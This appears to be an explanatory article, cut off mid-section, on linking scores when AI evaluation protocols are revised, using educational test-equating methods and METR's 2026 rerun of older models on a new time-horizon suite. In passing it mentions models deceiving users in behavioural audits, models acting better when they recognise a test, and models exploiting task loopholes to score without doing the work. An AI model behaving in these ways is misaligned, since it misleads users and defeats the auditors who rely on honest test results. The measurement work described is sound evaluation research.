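# Rerunning Older AI Models on New Audit Protocols to Link Old and New Scores

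## How giving the same test-takers both tests links two score scales

A behavioural audit tests how an AI model acts when a situation invites it to do something wrong, such as deceiving a user or helping with a harmful request. In many audits, a second AI model (the investigator model) plays the users and tools that the tested model (the target model) encounters, and a third (the judge model) reads the transcript and scores the behaviour. The audit protocol is everything that determines how the test is run and scored: the scenarios, the investigator and judge models, the settings, and the scaffold, which is the software that gives the target its prompts and tools and lets it act in a loop. Auditors revise their protocols when, for example, target models start to recognise the old scenarios or a better judge model comes out. A revision can change a model's score even though the model has not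 changed.

Suppose an audit scores misbehaviour, with higher scores being worse. A new model scores 2.0 on the revised version, and an older model's published score on the previous version is also 2.0. These scores alone don't show which model behaves better. The new scenarios may provoke more misbehaviour than the old ones, in which case the new model behaves better, or the new judge model may be more lenient, in which case the older model does. Exam boards have the same difficulty. Kolen (1988), in *An NCME Instructional Module on Traditional Equating Methodology*, imagines a 40-question test on which the average rises from 27 to 30 between two years with different questions. The questions may have become easier, the students may have become better, or both, and the averages alone don't show which.

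One remedy is to give the same test-takers both versions and compare their scores. The statistics behind this method are about a century old. *Scaling, Equating, and Linking* (Moses, 2025) traces them to the Army Alpha, an intelligence test for American recruits in the First World War, whose makers wrote several forms to prevent cheating and then had to check that the forms were equally hard. The method suits AI models better than people, who change in the years between tests, because a legacy model (one that a newer model has superseded) can in principle take a test written years after its release with exactly the weights it had on the day it came out.

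### Linking and equating

Linking means finding a rule that converts scores on one test to the scale of another. Equating is the strictest kind of linking, and it lets users treat scores from the two tests as interchangeable. Moses lists six requirements for equating. The two tests must measure the same thing, under the same conditions, and with equal and high reliability (roughly, the consistency of a score over repeated testing). Test-takers should have no reason to prefer one version to the other. The conversion rule must be the same whichever group of test-takers supplies the data (population invariance). The rule must also be symmetric, so that converting a score to the new scale and back returns the original score.

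Real pairs of tests are unlikely to meet all six requirements perfectly, and a revised audit usually misses some of them by design. If the revision adds scenarios about sabotage to an audit that covered only dishonesty, the new score measures something else. Equating cannot correct for this because, as Kolen explains, it adjusts for differences in difficulty but not in content. A new judge model breaks the requirement of equal conditions. An auditor can usually hope only for a weaker link, which puts the scores of a particular group of models on comparable scales without making the two audits interchangeable.

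An auditor could avoid linking by reporting only how each model compares with others in the same round. Kolen considers the exam equivalent, where a board sets the average of every sitting to 50, and finds two faults. A student who sits the exam with a weak group gets an undeserved advantage, and the average can't show a trend because it is always 50. For audits the second fault is probably more serious, since people often consult them to learn whether successive models are behaving better.

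### Who takes which test

Designs for collecting linking data differ in who takes which test. In the single-group design, the same test-takers take both. If a large group averages 72 on the old form of an exam and 77 on the new one, the new form is about five points easier, because the same people took both. In an audit, the group is the common models, meaning those with scores on both the old and the new version.

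The random-groups design randomly splits the test-takers into two halves and gives each half a different test. Random assignment makes the halves roughly alike, so the difference between their average scores again estimates the difference in difficulty, and nobody has to take both tests. This works well with thousands of students but badly with ten models, because a random split would put the three worst-behaved models in the same half one time in six.

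The common-item design gives different tests to different groups, with some questions in both tests. Performance on the shared questions shows how far the groups differ, and the analyst attributes the rest of the score difference to the tests. In one of Kolen's examples, Group A averages 72 on one form and Group B averages 77 on another, which makes the second form look easier. But Group B answered 75% of the shared questions correctly and Group A only 65%, so Group B is more able and the second form may well be harder. The design requires strong statistical assumptions, and the shared questions have to be a small version of the whole test. In an audit, the shared scenarios would also have to run with the same investigator model, scaffold and judge model in both versions. Otherwise, a difference in scores on those scenarios would reflect both the models being tested and the changes in the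 audit setup.

### The linear rule

Lord (1950), in *Notes on Comparable Scales for Test Scores*, gave an early definition of what a conversion should achieve: the scales of two equally reliable tests are comparable, for a given group, when that group's score distributions on them are identical. Matching whole distributions takes a lot of data. A simpler rule matches the mean and the standard deviation, the usual measure of spread. An old score x then corresponds to the new score y that lies the same number of standard deviations from its own mean:

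[y − mean(Y)] / SD(Y) = [x − mean(X)] / SD(X)

Solving for y gives the linear rule:

y = mean(Y) + [SD(Y)/SD(X)](x − mean(X))

Here are invented scores for five common models, with the score that the rule assigns to each.

| Model | Old test | New test | Old score converted by the rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.0 | 1.6 | 1.58 |
| B | 1.5 | 2.2 | 2.29 |
| C | 2.0 | 3.1 | 3.00 |
| D | 2.5 | 3.7 | 3.71 |
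| E | 3.0 | 4.4 | 4.42 |

The old scores have a mean of 2.0 and a standard deviation of 0.79, and the new scores have a mean of 3.0 and a standard deviation of 1.12. The slope of the line is the new standard deviation divided by the old one, about 1.42, so an old score x converts to a new score y = 3.0 + 1.42(x − 2.0). An old score of 2.4, which none of the five models got, becomes about 3.57.

The new model behaves better than the older one, as far as this audit can measure. The older model's 2.0 on the old scale corresponds to 3.0 on the new scale, one point worse than the new model's 2.0. Applying the rule in reverse puts the new model at about 1.30 on the old scale.

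A simpler rule would add the difference in means, 1.0, to every old score. It agrees with the linear rule at the average but is wrong at the ends, giving Model A 2.0 instead of its actual 1.6 and Model E 4.0 instead of 4.4. The revised audit in this example separates good and bad behaviour more widely than the old one did, and adding a constant cannot reflect that. A more flexible method, equipercentile equating, pairs scores that have the same percentile rank, so it can follow a curve. Kolen illustrates it with a mathematics test that more than 3,000 people took. Five models supply only five points on each curve, which is too few to distinguish a real bend from chance.

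### Why shared test-takers make the link precise

Some models misbehave much more than others. If different models take the two tests, the average scores may differ partly because one group contains worse models. Giving both tests to the same models cancels most of this variation, because a badly behaved model raises both averages.

Let N test-takers take each test, let both sets of scores have standard deviation s, and let r be the correlation between scores on the two tests when the same people take both. The mean of N scores has variance s²/N. If separate groups take the tests, the variances of the two means add, so the estimated difference in means has variance 2s²/N. If the same group takes both, the two means tend to rise and fall together, which reduces the variance of the difference to s²/N + s²/N − 2rs²/N, or 2s²(1 − r)/N. At a correlation of 0.8, this is a fifth of the variance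 with separate groups, and at 0.9 it is a tenth. If the scores were uncorrelated, using the same group would not reduce the variance.

The difference in means is only part of the linear rule, because the data also have to supply the slope. Zeng (1991), in *Standard Errors of Linear Equating for the Single-Group Design*, restates a formula of Lord's for the variance of a converted score:

SD(Y)²(1 − r)[z²(1 + r) + 2]/N

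In this formula, z is the distance of the old score from the old mean, in standard deviations. At the mean, z is zero and the formula reduces to 2s²(1 − r)/N, the result above. Far from the mean, the z² term dominates, because a small error in the slope causes a larger error in the converted score the farther the old score is from the mean.

The five invented models' old and new scores have a correlation of 0.998, much higher than a real audit is likely to produce, and the standard error (the square root of the variance) at an old score of 2.4 is only 0.03. With a correlation of 0.9 and everything else the same, it is 0.25, so the converted score of 3.57 could easily be 3.2 or 3.9. For an old score of 4.0, well beyond the worst of the five, the standard error would be 0.60. If a separate group of five models took each test, the standard error would be 0.71 even at the mean, which is large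 compared with the difference of 1.0 between the two tests.

These figures are rough. The formula assumes a large sample and normally distributed scores, and Zeng tested it in simulations with 100 and 500 test-takers, not five. It worked well when the scores were nearly symmetric. When most simulated test-takers scored high and a tail of them scored low, the formula understated the error for low scores and overstated it for high ones. An audit on which most models score low and a few worrying ones score high has the opposite skew, so by the same logic the formula would understate the error for the high scores.

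### What the design costs with people

Giving people both tests doubles the testing time, which Kolen notes is often not feasible. Students who are tired by the second test also do worse on it, which makes it look harder than it is, while students who have warmed up do better, which makes it look easier.

It is hard to predict which effect will be larger. In *Test length and cognitive fatigue*, Ackerman and Kanfer (2009) gave people SAT sessions of three and a half, four and a half and five and a half hours. Participants felt more tired as a session went on, yet average scores were higher in the longer sessions than in the shortest. Fox News' *Fatigue May Be Reason for Dip in SAT Scores* reported that students typically gain 30 points in mathematics and reading combined on a second attempt at the SAT, although some of that gain must come from real learning between the two dates.

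The standard defence against order effects is counterbalancing, in which half of the group takes the old test first and the other half takes the new one first. Kolen describes how exam boards print booklets in both orders and stack them alternately, so that each student gets the opposite order from the next. If taking a test second helps or hurts equally in both orders, the effect cancels. Otherwise the analyst has to make an assumption about the effect. Koutsopoulos (1961), in *A Linear Practice Effect Solution for the Counterbalanced Case of Equating*, derived one correction that assumes practice affects everybody equally and another that assumes the effect changes linearly with a person's first score. Qu (2007), in *The Effect of Weighting in Kernel Equating Using Counter-Balanced Designs*, compared treating all the data as one group, treating them as two separate groups, and a newer method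 that gives the two orders adjustable weights. The newer method includes the other two as special cases, but the user still has to choose the weights.

The 2005 revision of the SAT, an American college admissions test, illustrates these drawbacks. The new version replaced analogy questions with short reading passages, dropped one type of mathematics question and covered more advanced mathematics. The College Board, which owns the SAT, wanted colleges to interpret the new scores the same way as the old ones, and the Educational Testing Service ran a field trial in spring 2003 to find out whether they could. Thousands of eleventh-grade students took part (Bridgeman and Cline, 2007, *Effects of Extra Time on Performance on New SAT Questions*).

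Jinghua Liu and Michael Walker describe the planning in a chapter of Dorans, Pommerich and Holland's *Linking and Aligning Scores and Scales* (2007). Ideally, the same students would have taken both complete tests. The old test lasted three hours and the new one more than three and a half, so with instructions, breaks and handing out papers, the sitting would have run past seven and a half hours. Splitting it in two would have taken up two school days. Instead, some students took one complete test, old or new, in a random-groups design. Others took one old section and its new counterpart, such as old verbal and new critical reading, with the order reversed in half of the booklets.

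The planned sample sizes show that a single group needs far fewer students than separate groups for the same precision. The planners would accept a standard error of 10 points, on a scale with a standard deviation of 110, across roughly the middle 99% of scores. Two separate groups would need at least 4,850 students each, or 9,700 in total. A single group would need 975, on the cautious assumption that old and new sections would correlate at only 0.80. Because each student in the single group takes both tests, the separate groups would require about five times as many test sittings. Liu and Walker then recommended raising the 975 to 3,000, mainly to have enough students from smaller ethnic groups to check whether the conversion held for them too.

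The actual correlations were higher. Brennan, in *Tests in Transition*, a commentary in the same volume, gives 0.912 for the verbal and critical reading sections and 0.922 for mathematics. His benchmark for high-stakes tests is that knowing one score should cut the uncertainty about the other by at least half, which requires a correlation of about 0.866. Both pairs met this threshold, which he calls somewhat arbitrary. Liu, Feigenbaum and Dorans (2005), in *Invariance of Linkings of the Revised 2005 SAT Reasoning Test*, found nearly the same conversion for male and female students. Liu and Walker concluded that calling the result "equating" might be defensible. Brennan was slightly more reserved, partly because the students in the trial were not taking a real admissions test.

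### What changes when the test-takers are AI models

Most of these problems disappear for a model that keeps no memory between sessions. Every session starts from the same weights and an empty context, so the first test can't cause fatigue or practice effects on the second, and counterbalancing is unnecessary. This helps because legacy models mostly take the tests in one fixed order, the old version when it was current and the new one later. With human test-takers, that would be a serious flaw. In another chapter of the volume by Dorans and colleagues, Kolen writes that a single-group design in which everyone takes the tests in the same order is difficult to justify, because no one can estimate or remove the order effect.

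Giving a model both tests doubles the testing time, which adds computing and staff costs. These added costs may be smaller than they sound, because the old scores often exist already and only the new test has to be run. All of this assumes that the tester turns off any feature that carries notes from one session to the next, and can access the same snapshot for both tests. A snapshot is one fixed set of a model's weights, usually with a date in its name.

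For AI models, exposure to a test during training takes the place of practice. When auditors publish their scenarios and scoring instructions, the text can end up in later models' training data, so a newer model may have trained on the old test before taking it. But a legacy model's training data cannot contain a test written after its training ended.

Exposure to a behavioural test can change a model's score, even though the test has no answer key to memorise. A model that has trained on the scenarios may recognise them as a test, which researchers call evaluation awareness, and behave better there than elsewhere. Training on published transcripts full of misbehaviour could conceivably make a model behave worse.

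Models that trained on the old scenarios can distort the conversion rule and so the converted scores of other models. Suppose that Models A and B in the table are the newest of the five and trained on the old scenarios, and that without this exposure they would have scored 1.4 and 1.8 on the old test instead of 1.0 and 1.5. Their scores on the new test stay the same. The rule should then have had a slope of about 1.81 and converted an old score of 2.0 to about 2.75. The rule based on the contaminated scores converts it to 3.00, which makes an older model that never trained on the scenarios look about a quarter of a point worse than it should.

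Counterbalancing cannot help with this problem, because publication and training dates determine which models could have seen which version in training. Using common models whose training ended before the old audit came out avoids the problem, since neither version can have been in their training data. But these are also the oldest models, so they may differ most from the ones people now care about, and they may be the hardest to access.

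Auditors could also release most of the scenarios and keep a set secret for linking. Some American states require exam boards to release the questions that count towards a student's score. Kolen describes how a board can keep the shared questions secret under such a law by putting them in a separate section that does not count.

### Retaking the test, converting a score and repeating a run

An auditor doesn't need a conversion rule for a model that can still be run on the new test. If the older model in the opening puzzle is Model C, and its developer still serves it, the auditor can run it on the revised audit, get 3.1, and compare that score directly with the new model's 2.0. The converted score, 3.0, is an estimate of Model C's revised-audit score based on the whole group's results. It can be wrong because of error in the fitted line or because Model C differs from the group's overall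 pattern.

Converting scores is appropriate in two cases. The first is when a model cannot take the new audit, typically because it has been retired, meaning its developer has stopped serving it to the public. The second is when a threshold was set on the old scale. For example, if a company has promised extra review for any model that scores above 2.4 on the old audit, the linear rule converts that threshold to 3.57 on the new one.

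Strictly speaking, the two uses call for different formulas. The linear rule aligns two scales. Estimating what one particular retired model would have scored is a matter of prediction, and there Moses gives a second formula, the regression line, which multiplies the slope by the correlation:

y = mean(Y) + r[SD(Y)/SD(X)](x − mean(X))

The regression line pulls its estimates towards the average, because an extreme score on one test is partly luck and the score on another test tends to be less extreme. In the invented data, where the correlation is 0.998, the two lines almost coincide. With a correlation of 0.8, a retired model with an old score of 3.0 would get 4.42 from the linear rule and 4.14 from the regression. The linear rule is still the right choice for the threshold, because the regression is not symmetric. Predicting the new score from the old and then the old from the new does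 not return the original score.

AI models can also take the same test many times, which exam boards can hardly ask of students. Scores vary from run to run because the replies of the model, the investigator and the judge all involve chance. Averaging over runs reduces this noise within each model, but it does not add test-takers. Two models can react differently to a revision, with one doing much worse under the new scenarios and the other hardly changing, and we can learn how common each reaction is only by testing more models.

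A formula makes the limit visible. Let s_d be the standard deviation, between models, of the true change from old test to new, let s_e be the standard deviation of the noise in a single run, and let each of N models do K runs on each test. The variance of the estimated average change is

(s_d² + 2s_e²/K)/N

Adding runs shrinks only the second term, while adding models shrinks both. If s_d is 0.3 and s_e is 0.4, five models with one run per test give a standard error of 0.29. Ten runs per test lower it to 0.16 and a hundred lower it to 0.14, but more runs can't bring it below 0.13. Twenty models with one run per test also reach 0.14, with a twenty-fifth of the computing that five models with a hundred runs need.

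Repeated runs raise the correlation between the two tests by reducing noise in the scores, but only up to the correlation that noise-free scores would have. The SAT sections had reliabilities between 0.91 and 0.93, from which Brennan infers that the correlation between true scores was close to 1, so nearly all the disagreement between old and new sections was noise. For an audit whose scenarios have changed, the correlation between true scores may be lower. Repeated runs also do not count as additional test-takers in the error formula. Entering 100 runs of each of five models as N = 500 instead of N = 5, with the same correlation, makes the standard error ten times too small.

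## METR's rerun of 14 older models on its 2026 task suite

METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, tests how capable AI models are. In January 2026 it revised its best-known test and ran 14 existing models on the new version. METR's announcement of the revision gives old and new scores side by side, along with extra runs that help explain the differences. The test measures capability, not alignment, so a model can score very high and still deceive its users. The rerun is relevant here because METR documented it in detail and a behavioural audit would run into many of the same problems.

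### What a time horizon measures

METR measures models by their 50% time horizon, which *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa et al., 2025) introduced. This is the length of task, in human working time, that a model has a 50% chance of completing. The tasks come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. METR times skilled people who are paid to do them or, failing that, estimates how long they would take. Models are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, according to METR's results page, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*.

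Each model attempts every task several times, and METR fits a curve to the results:

P(success) = 1/[1 + (t/h)^β]

Here t is the time the task takes a human, h is the model's horizon, and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the probability of success is one half. METR fits h and β separately for each model, so a model's horizon doesn't depend on which other models METR tests.

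Horizons measured on two sets of tasks need linking, even though both are in minutes, because human time doesn't fully determine how hard a task is for a model. Among tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, OpenAI's GPT-5 always solved about a third, never solved another third, and sometimes solved the rest. A suite with more of the tasks it always solved would give GPT-5 a longer horizon, even with the same human times.

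### The revision and the models METR reran

METR calls the old version Time Horizon 1.0 and the new one Time Horizon 1.1. The old suite had 170 tasks. METR removed 15, altered 53 and added 73, bringing the total to 228. Only 102 tasks (45% of the new suite) carried over unchanged. Most of the removed or altered tasks had confusing descriptions, scoring errors, or loopholes that let a model score without doing the work. The added tasks all came from HCAST, a collection METR had already used, but had passed METR's quality checks too late for the first version. The number of tasks that take people eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31, which improved METR's ability to measure strong models. METR had measured human times for only five of those 31 and estimated the rest.

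METR also replaced Vivaria, a testing platform it built in 2023, with Inspect, an open-source platform from the UK AI Security Institute. On Vivaria, METR mostly used the scaffolds Triframe and Modular. It now mostly uses Triframe and ReAct, which is very similar to Modular (METR 2026, note on scaffolds). A comparison of Vivaria with Inspect therefore covers both the platforms and their scaffolds.

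METR had 1.0 estimates for 33 models and reran 14 of them. It gives three reasons for leaving models out:

- Some models were no longer publicly available.
- Some, such as GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5, would have needed major changes to the part of the scaffold through which a model calls tools.
- Some were so far behind the best models at the time of their release that they were unlikely to change the trend.

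METR doesn't say how many of the 19 omitted models fall under each reason.

Only lack of access made a rerun impossible. METR could have adapted the scaffold for GPT-3, but GPT-3 would then have taken a somewhat different test from the other models. Leaving out models far from the frontier made sense for METR's purpose of tracking the best models over time. But a mediocre model is as useful as a leading one for working out how 1.0 scores convert to 1.1 scores. Other things being equal, the standard error of an average change is about 1.5 times as large with 14 models as with 33.

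Rerunning a model also takes work. METR launches six runs of each task, or more than 1,000 runs per model, and often has to restart them because the software or a task breaks. Staff then check whether the model had a large enough text budget and review any run in which it may have exploited a loophole. This process typically takes at least one to two weeks per model.

METR can still add to the set of models scored on both versions while developers keep serving the ones it left out. In March 2026, it published 1.1 curves for 20 models in a post on its modelling assumptions. The 20 models included GPT-5.1-Codex-Max and Claude Opus 4.1, which had only 1.0 estimates in January.

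### Old and new estimates

The announcement gives both estimates for seven of the 14 models. The figures are in minutes, and the last two columns give the confidence intervals. GPT-4 0314 and GPT-4 1106 are snapshots from March and November 2023.

| Model | Version 1.0 | Version 1.1 | Change | Interval, 1.0 | Interval, 1.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 0314 | 5.4 | 3.5 | −35% | 2.5–10.3 | 1.6–6.9 |
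| GPT-4 1106 | 8.5 | 3.6 | −57% | 4.0–16.1 | 1.6–7.5 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 | 60 | +7% | 28–94 | 32–106 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 86 | 101 | +18% | 44–144 | 58–170 |
| o3 | 94 | 121 | +29% | 48–165 | 74–201 |
| GPT-5 | 138 | 214 | +55% | 68–281 | 117–480 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 | 320 | +11% | 110–1,268 | 170–729 |

The seven models stayed in the same order, but the gaps between them changed. The later GPT-4 snapshot had a horizon 57% longer than the earlier one on the old version, but the two were almost equal on the new version. Claude Opus 4.5's horizon was about twice GPT-5's on the old version and about one and a half times GPT-5's on the new one.

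METR says that the new estimates generally lie within the old confidence intervals. Six of these seven do, and GPT-4 1106 falls just below its interval. This is less reassuring than it sounds, because the intervals show how much an estimate might change with a new set of tasks as well as new runs. The two suites share many tasks, and METR ran the same models on both, so much of the error should be common to the two scores and the changes should be much smaller than the intervals allow.

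The additional long tasks made the estimates for strong models more precise. The upper limit for Claude Opus 4.5 fell from 4.4 times its estimate on the old version to 2.3 times its estimate on the new one.

### Separating the scaffold from the tasks

METR changed the tasks and the scaffold in the same revision, so the table alone can't show which of them moved a score. To find out, METR ran five models on the old tasks in both Vivaria and Inspect, and three of the five on the new tasks in both. These are the horizons in minutes:

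| Model | Old tasks, Vivaria | Old tasks, Inspect | New tasks, Vivaria | New tasks, Inspect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 9.2 | 6.0 | 6 | 5 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 | 59 | 56 | 57 |
| o3 | 94 | 78 | 116 | 119 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 122 | 164 | – | – |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 | 270 | – | – |

From the first and last columns alone, METR would have known only that o3's horizon rose from 94 to 119 minutes. The new tasks might have suited o3 better while the new scaffold made no difference, the tasks might have suited it much better while the scaffold held it back, or the scaffold alone might have raised its score. Including more models in both columns would not have shown which explanation was right, because every model would have had both changes at once. An auditor who introduces new scenarios and a new judge model at the same time has the same problem.

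The middle columns help separate the effect of the tasks from that of the scaffold. Moving o3 to Inspect lowered its horizon by 17% on the old tasks and raised it by 3% on the new ones. The rise from 94 to 119 therefore came from the change in tasks, perhaps with some random variation between runs, and the scaffold change, if anything, reduced it.

The cause of the fall in GPT-4o's horizon from 9.2 to 5 minutes is less clear. Changing only the scaffold lowers it to 6.0 minutes, and changing only the tasks lowers it to about 6, so whichever change comes first appears to account for most of the fall. Statisticians call this an interaction, meaning that the effect of one change depends on whether the other has already been made. It could also be noise, because the estimates are so uncertain and the new-task figures are rounded to whole minutes.

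The five models' results on the old tasks fell by an average of about 6% from Vivaria to Inspect, calculated on a logarithmic scale. The standard error was about 12 percentage points, so the data are compatible with no average effect. But changes for individual models ranged from −35% to +34%, so the scaffold could still matter for any one model.

METR also used a more sensitive check, a paired t-test, which compared each model's success rates in the two set-ups task by task and tested whether the average difference was larger than chance would produce. GPT-4o and o3 did significantly better under Vivaria, and METR concludes that both were somewhat sensitive to the scaffold, including its prompts. Claude Sonnet 4.5 showed no significant difference, although its horizon rose by a third. A horizon of two or three hours depends heavily on a limited number of long tasks, so different results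 on a few of them can change it a lot while hardly affecting the average success rate.

METR ran a similar test for each task across the five models and found a significant difference on only three tasks. Scores were higher under Vivaria on 51 tasks and higher under Inspect on 31, an imbalance METR attributes mainly to GPT-4o and o3. It found no systematic pattern among the tasks with the largest differences.

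METR concludes that the scaffold accounts for a relatively small share of the changes in the published estimates. Results from the three models it ran on the new tasks in both set-ups support this. However, METR did not include GPT-5 and GPT-4 1106, the two models in the earlier table whose estimates changed most, so its conclusion about them is extrapolated from the other three.

### When a scaffold suits some models better than others

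A new scaffold may not change every model's score by the same proportion, so a single conversion rule may be unable to correct for it. ReAct is a simple loop in which the model takes an action, sees the result and takes another. Before each action in Triframe, one copy of the model gives strategic advice, several others propose actions, and further copies rate the proposals. The scaffold then carries out the highest-rated one. Preliminary measurements in METR's note on scaffolds suggest that Claude Opus 4.5 does better with ReAct and GPT-5 does better with Triframe. If so, switching from one to the other would change the gap between the two models.

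The same note compares METR's scaffolds with Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, commercial scaffolds that each company has optimised for its own models. METR resampled its data many times to see how often each scaffold produced the longer time horizon. Claude Code beat ReAct in 50.7% of the samples with Claude Opus 4.5, and Codex beat Triframe in 14.5% with GPT-5. Neither difference was statistically significant. Quadrupling Claude Code's token budget hardly changed the result.

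The transcripts suggest why a well-made product may not help. People normally use Claude Code and Codex interactively, but METR's tests have no user, and GPT-5 in Codex often ended a run by offering to do more work. METR also found that its scoring code had rejected some correct answers because of extra spaces or line breaks, and it rescored those runs. Without a manual check, a fault like that would look like a difference in capability.

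METR chooses a scaffold for each new model after trying the model on a small set of development tasks. Scaffolds also varied in the earlier results. Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* reports that most models used the Modular scaffold, which METR modified slightly for OpenAI's o1 and o1-preview. Choosing a scaffold to suit each model makes sense for a capability test, which aims to find out how much a model can do. A behavioural audit has no equivalent of a best score. If a model deceives users in one scaffold and is honest in another, both results may matter. Using different scaffolds for different models also makes the models harder to compare.

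### Testing two models before they disappeared

METR did not run two of the 14 models in Inspect. It ran GPT-4-32k-0314 (a version of the March 2023 GPT-4) and o1-preview on the new tasks while it was still using Vivaria, before OpenAI deprecated them. Deprecation strictly means advance notice of retirement, but METR may mean the retirement itself, after which it could no longer have run the models.

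The 1.1 scores of these two models come from the new tasks and the old scaffold, so they aren't fully comparable with those of the other 12. But they are still much more useful than no scores, because the tasks were the larger change. METR's runs of GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and o3 on the new tasks also give some idea of how much the change of scaffold matters, since those three models' scores differed little between scaffolds.

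If the same variant of GPT-4 0314 supplied the old score, the new tasks or random variation must explain its 35% fall, because the model never ran on Inspect. GPT-4 1106 apparently did run on Inspect, and its horizon fell by 57%. If Inspect lowered that horizon by as much as it lowered GPT-4o's, between 17% and 35%, GPT-4 1106 would have had a horizon of about 4.3 to 5.5 minutes on Vivaria instead of 3.6. That would restore some or all of the gap between the two GPT-4 snapshots. METR did not test this, but this example shows how a mixture of scaffolds could distort a comparison between two old models.

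To use this approach, an auditor needs to have the new tasks ready before the old model becomes unavailable. The amount of warning depends on developers' retirement policies, which a later section covers. The new scaffold doesn't have to be ready by then, as long as some models remain available to run in both the old and new scaffolds.

### The trend that joins old and new scores

METR uses time horizons mainly to estimate how fast AI capability is growing. It plots the logarithm of each leading model's horizon against its release date and fits a straight line, whose slope gives the doubling time. Version 1.0 scores gave a doubling time of 196 days for the period since 2019. METR couldn't calculate a doubling time for the same period from version 1.1 scores alone, because it had not rerun any model from before 2023.

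Instead, METR joined the two sets of scores into one trend, using the old scores for GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 and the new scores for later models. The doubling time again came out at 196 days, although the points fit a straight line slightly less well. This agreement is weak evidence that the old and new scores belong on the same scale. Joining them treats an old score of 30 seconds as equal to a new one, but the two GPT-4 snapshots, the closest in age to those three models, had horizons 35% and 57% shorter on the new suite. If the earlier models would have fallen by similar proportions, the joined line should start lower and rise more steeply. But their scores might have changed less, because scores for such weak models depend mostly on very short tasks, and the 73 added tasks came from HCAST, which is not where METR gets its shortest ones.

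For models released since 2023, METR could compare the two versions more directly. The estimated doubling time fell from 165 days (confidence interval 129 to 211) to 131 days (107 to 161). METR describes this as 20% more rapid progress, but a doubling time about 20% shorter means a growth rate about 26% higher. Horizons grew about 4.6-fold a year by the old estimate and 6.9-fold by the new one. For models released since 2024, the estimated doubling time fell from 109 to 89 days.

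The two post-2023 trends use slightly different sets of models, but this doesn't seem to explain the change in doubling time. Fitting a line to just the seven models in the first table gives a doubling time of 174 days with their old scores and 138 days with their new ones, a reduction of 21%, which is almost exactly what METR found.

If both GPT-4 snapshots had been unavailable and METR had carried over their old scores, as it did for GPT-3, the doubling time from the same seven models would be 163 days instead of 138. Retesting those two models, which were more than two years old, accounts for about three quarters of the rise in the growth rate.

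Those two models' horizons also lie in a range that is hard to interpret. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed results for 26 AIs on 228 tasks without assuming that difficulty for an AI rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. In this analysis, difficulty hardly rises between about 2 and 30 minutes of human time, but rises almost linearly with the logarithm elsewhere. If a 5-minute task is nearly as hard for a model as a 15-minute one, a slight change in the model's success rate can move its estimated horizon by several minutes. The GPT-4 horizons, between 3.5 and 8.5 minutes, are in this flat region. Their large percentage falls may therefore reflect small differences in measured performance, and the faster post-2023 trend depends heavily on those falls.

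METR's explanation is that the new tasks probably come from a slightly different distribution of difficulty, so the two versions estimate slightly different trends. It considers the new suite better and accepts the change. Because the two suites don't measure quite the same thing, their scores can't be equated in the strict sense used in educational testing. METR did not convert the old scores of the models it left out of the rerun, though the next section fits such a conversion.

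### Later changes to the method and the suite

On 3 March 2026 METR corrected a mistake in its curve fitting. The procedure had penalized steep curves, which made every fitted curve slightly too shallow. This lengthened the 50% horizon for strong models and tended to shorten it for weak ones. The correction reduced recent models' horizons by up to 20% and affected earlier models less. All the January figures above predate it. Because the correction narrows the gap between strong and weak models' horizons, growth since 2023 should be somewhat slower than the 131-day doubling time implies.

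METR could apply this correction to every model whose results it had kept, including retired ones, because it only had to refit the curves. The same is true of other changes to the analysis. In its March post, METR tried several reasonable alternatives to its curve and found that they shortened recent models' 50% horizons by up to 35%. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalyzed the data with a focus on uncertainty in the human times and found that counting failed human attempts raised horizons by 28% to 47%. Doubling times changed by less than 10% in every variation. By comparison, the January revision shortened the post-2023 doubling time by about 20%. Unlike these changes to the analysis, measuring the effect of new tasks required running the models again.

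METR regards the choice of tasks as the largest source of uncertainty. Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026, had a horizon of almost 12 hours on the full suite. Without the 15% of tasks that are public, its horizon fell to 7 hours and 11 minutes. METR suspects the gap arose because a handful of optimisation tasks happened to suit the model. Training on the public tasks could also produce such a gap, but Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on them, and METR's simple checks found no sign that the model had memorised the tasks that caused the gap.

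The new suite also soon became too easy. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) described it as nearly saturated, meaning that the best models could already do almost all of its tasks. The journalist Timothy B. Lee (2026) noted in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that the confidence interval for Claude Opus 4.6's horizon ran from 5 to 66 hours. In May METR warned that it could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours with this suite. The warning doesn't affect the seven models in the table, whose horizons are all under six hours, but it limits how far anyone can extend the 1.1 trend to newer models.

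In November 2026 METR published a further update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). It adds more open-ended tasks, as well as tasks that would take people far longer than those in the original suite, according to *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026). In one of the open-ended tasks, models had to design new AI evaluations, which METR researchers then scored, whereas software could score all the tasks in version 1.1. The 1.1 horizons are now the old scores, and linking them to the November results again requires models that have been run on both versions.

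## Converting old METR scores to the new scale from seven models

When METR joined its old and new time horizons into one trend, it used the old scores of GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 without converting them to the new scale. A preprint from August 2026 estimated the missing conversion as part of examining whether public data can support forecasts that put dates on AI progress. Such forecasts often run a single trend line through scores from successive versions of a test.

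The analysis uses seven models with scores on both versions. It takes the base-2 logarithm of each score, so one unit is a doubling of the horizon, and fits a straight line by least squares. The slope is 1.206, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.021 to 1.390. Leaving out one model at a time gives slopes between 1.126 and 1.275.

If the slope were 1, the versions would differ only by a constant on this scale, and a single multiplier would convert every old horizon in minutes. The slope of 1.206 means that the new version spreads the models further apart. If one model's horizon is twice another's on the old version, it is about 2.3 times as long on the new one. No single multiplier can reproduce this spread. The best one for the seven pairs of scores that METR published in January is 0.96, which would give the March 2023 snapshot of GPT-4 a horizon of 5.2 minutes instead of the measured 3.5,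 and GPT-5 133 minutes instead of 214.

### Why METR's January table gives a steeper line

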